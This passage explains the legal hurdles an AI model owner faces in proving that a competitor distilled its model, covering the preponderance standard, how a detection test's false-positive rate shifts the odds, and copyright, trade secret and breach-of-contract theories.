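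Once the evidence is admitted, the owner in most civil cases has to prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. This standard applies to the probability that the claim is true given all the evidence, so it has no fixed relation to a p-value of 0.05. Chen and Du's test, for example, caught every distilled suspect. If its false-positive rate is 5.8%, the highest that 50 clean controls allow, a positive result multiplies the odds of distillation by about 17. That would raise the probability above 50% if the other evidence already made distillation at least 5.5% likely, and credible account records would make it far more likely than that. Claims of fraud often have to meet a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence.

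The owner also needs to show that the suspect broke a law. Copyright looks unpromising, because Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that distillation copies a model's behaviour, which copyright does not protect, and that AI-written answers generally have no copyright to infringe because they have no human author. US trade secret law allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering, although an owner could argue that using false accounts made the method improper.

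Breach of contract fits the accusations better, since Anthropic and the security agencies both say that the companies violated terms of use. The owner's burden of proof depends on which term was allegedly broken. Account records may be enough to show that someone opened accounts under false names or from a country where the service is not sold. To show that a company trained a competing model on the answers, the owner needs evidence about the model, such as a positive test. A developer who found Claude's answers on the public web may never have agreed to the terms, even if its model also tests positive.
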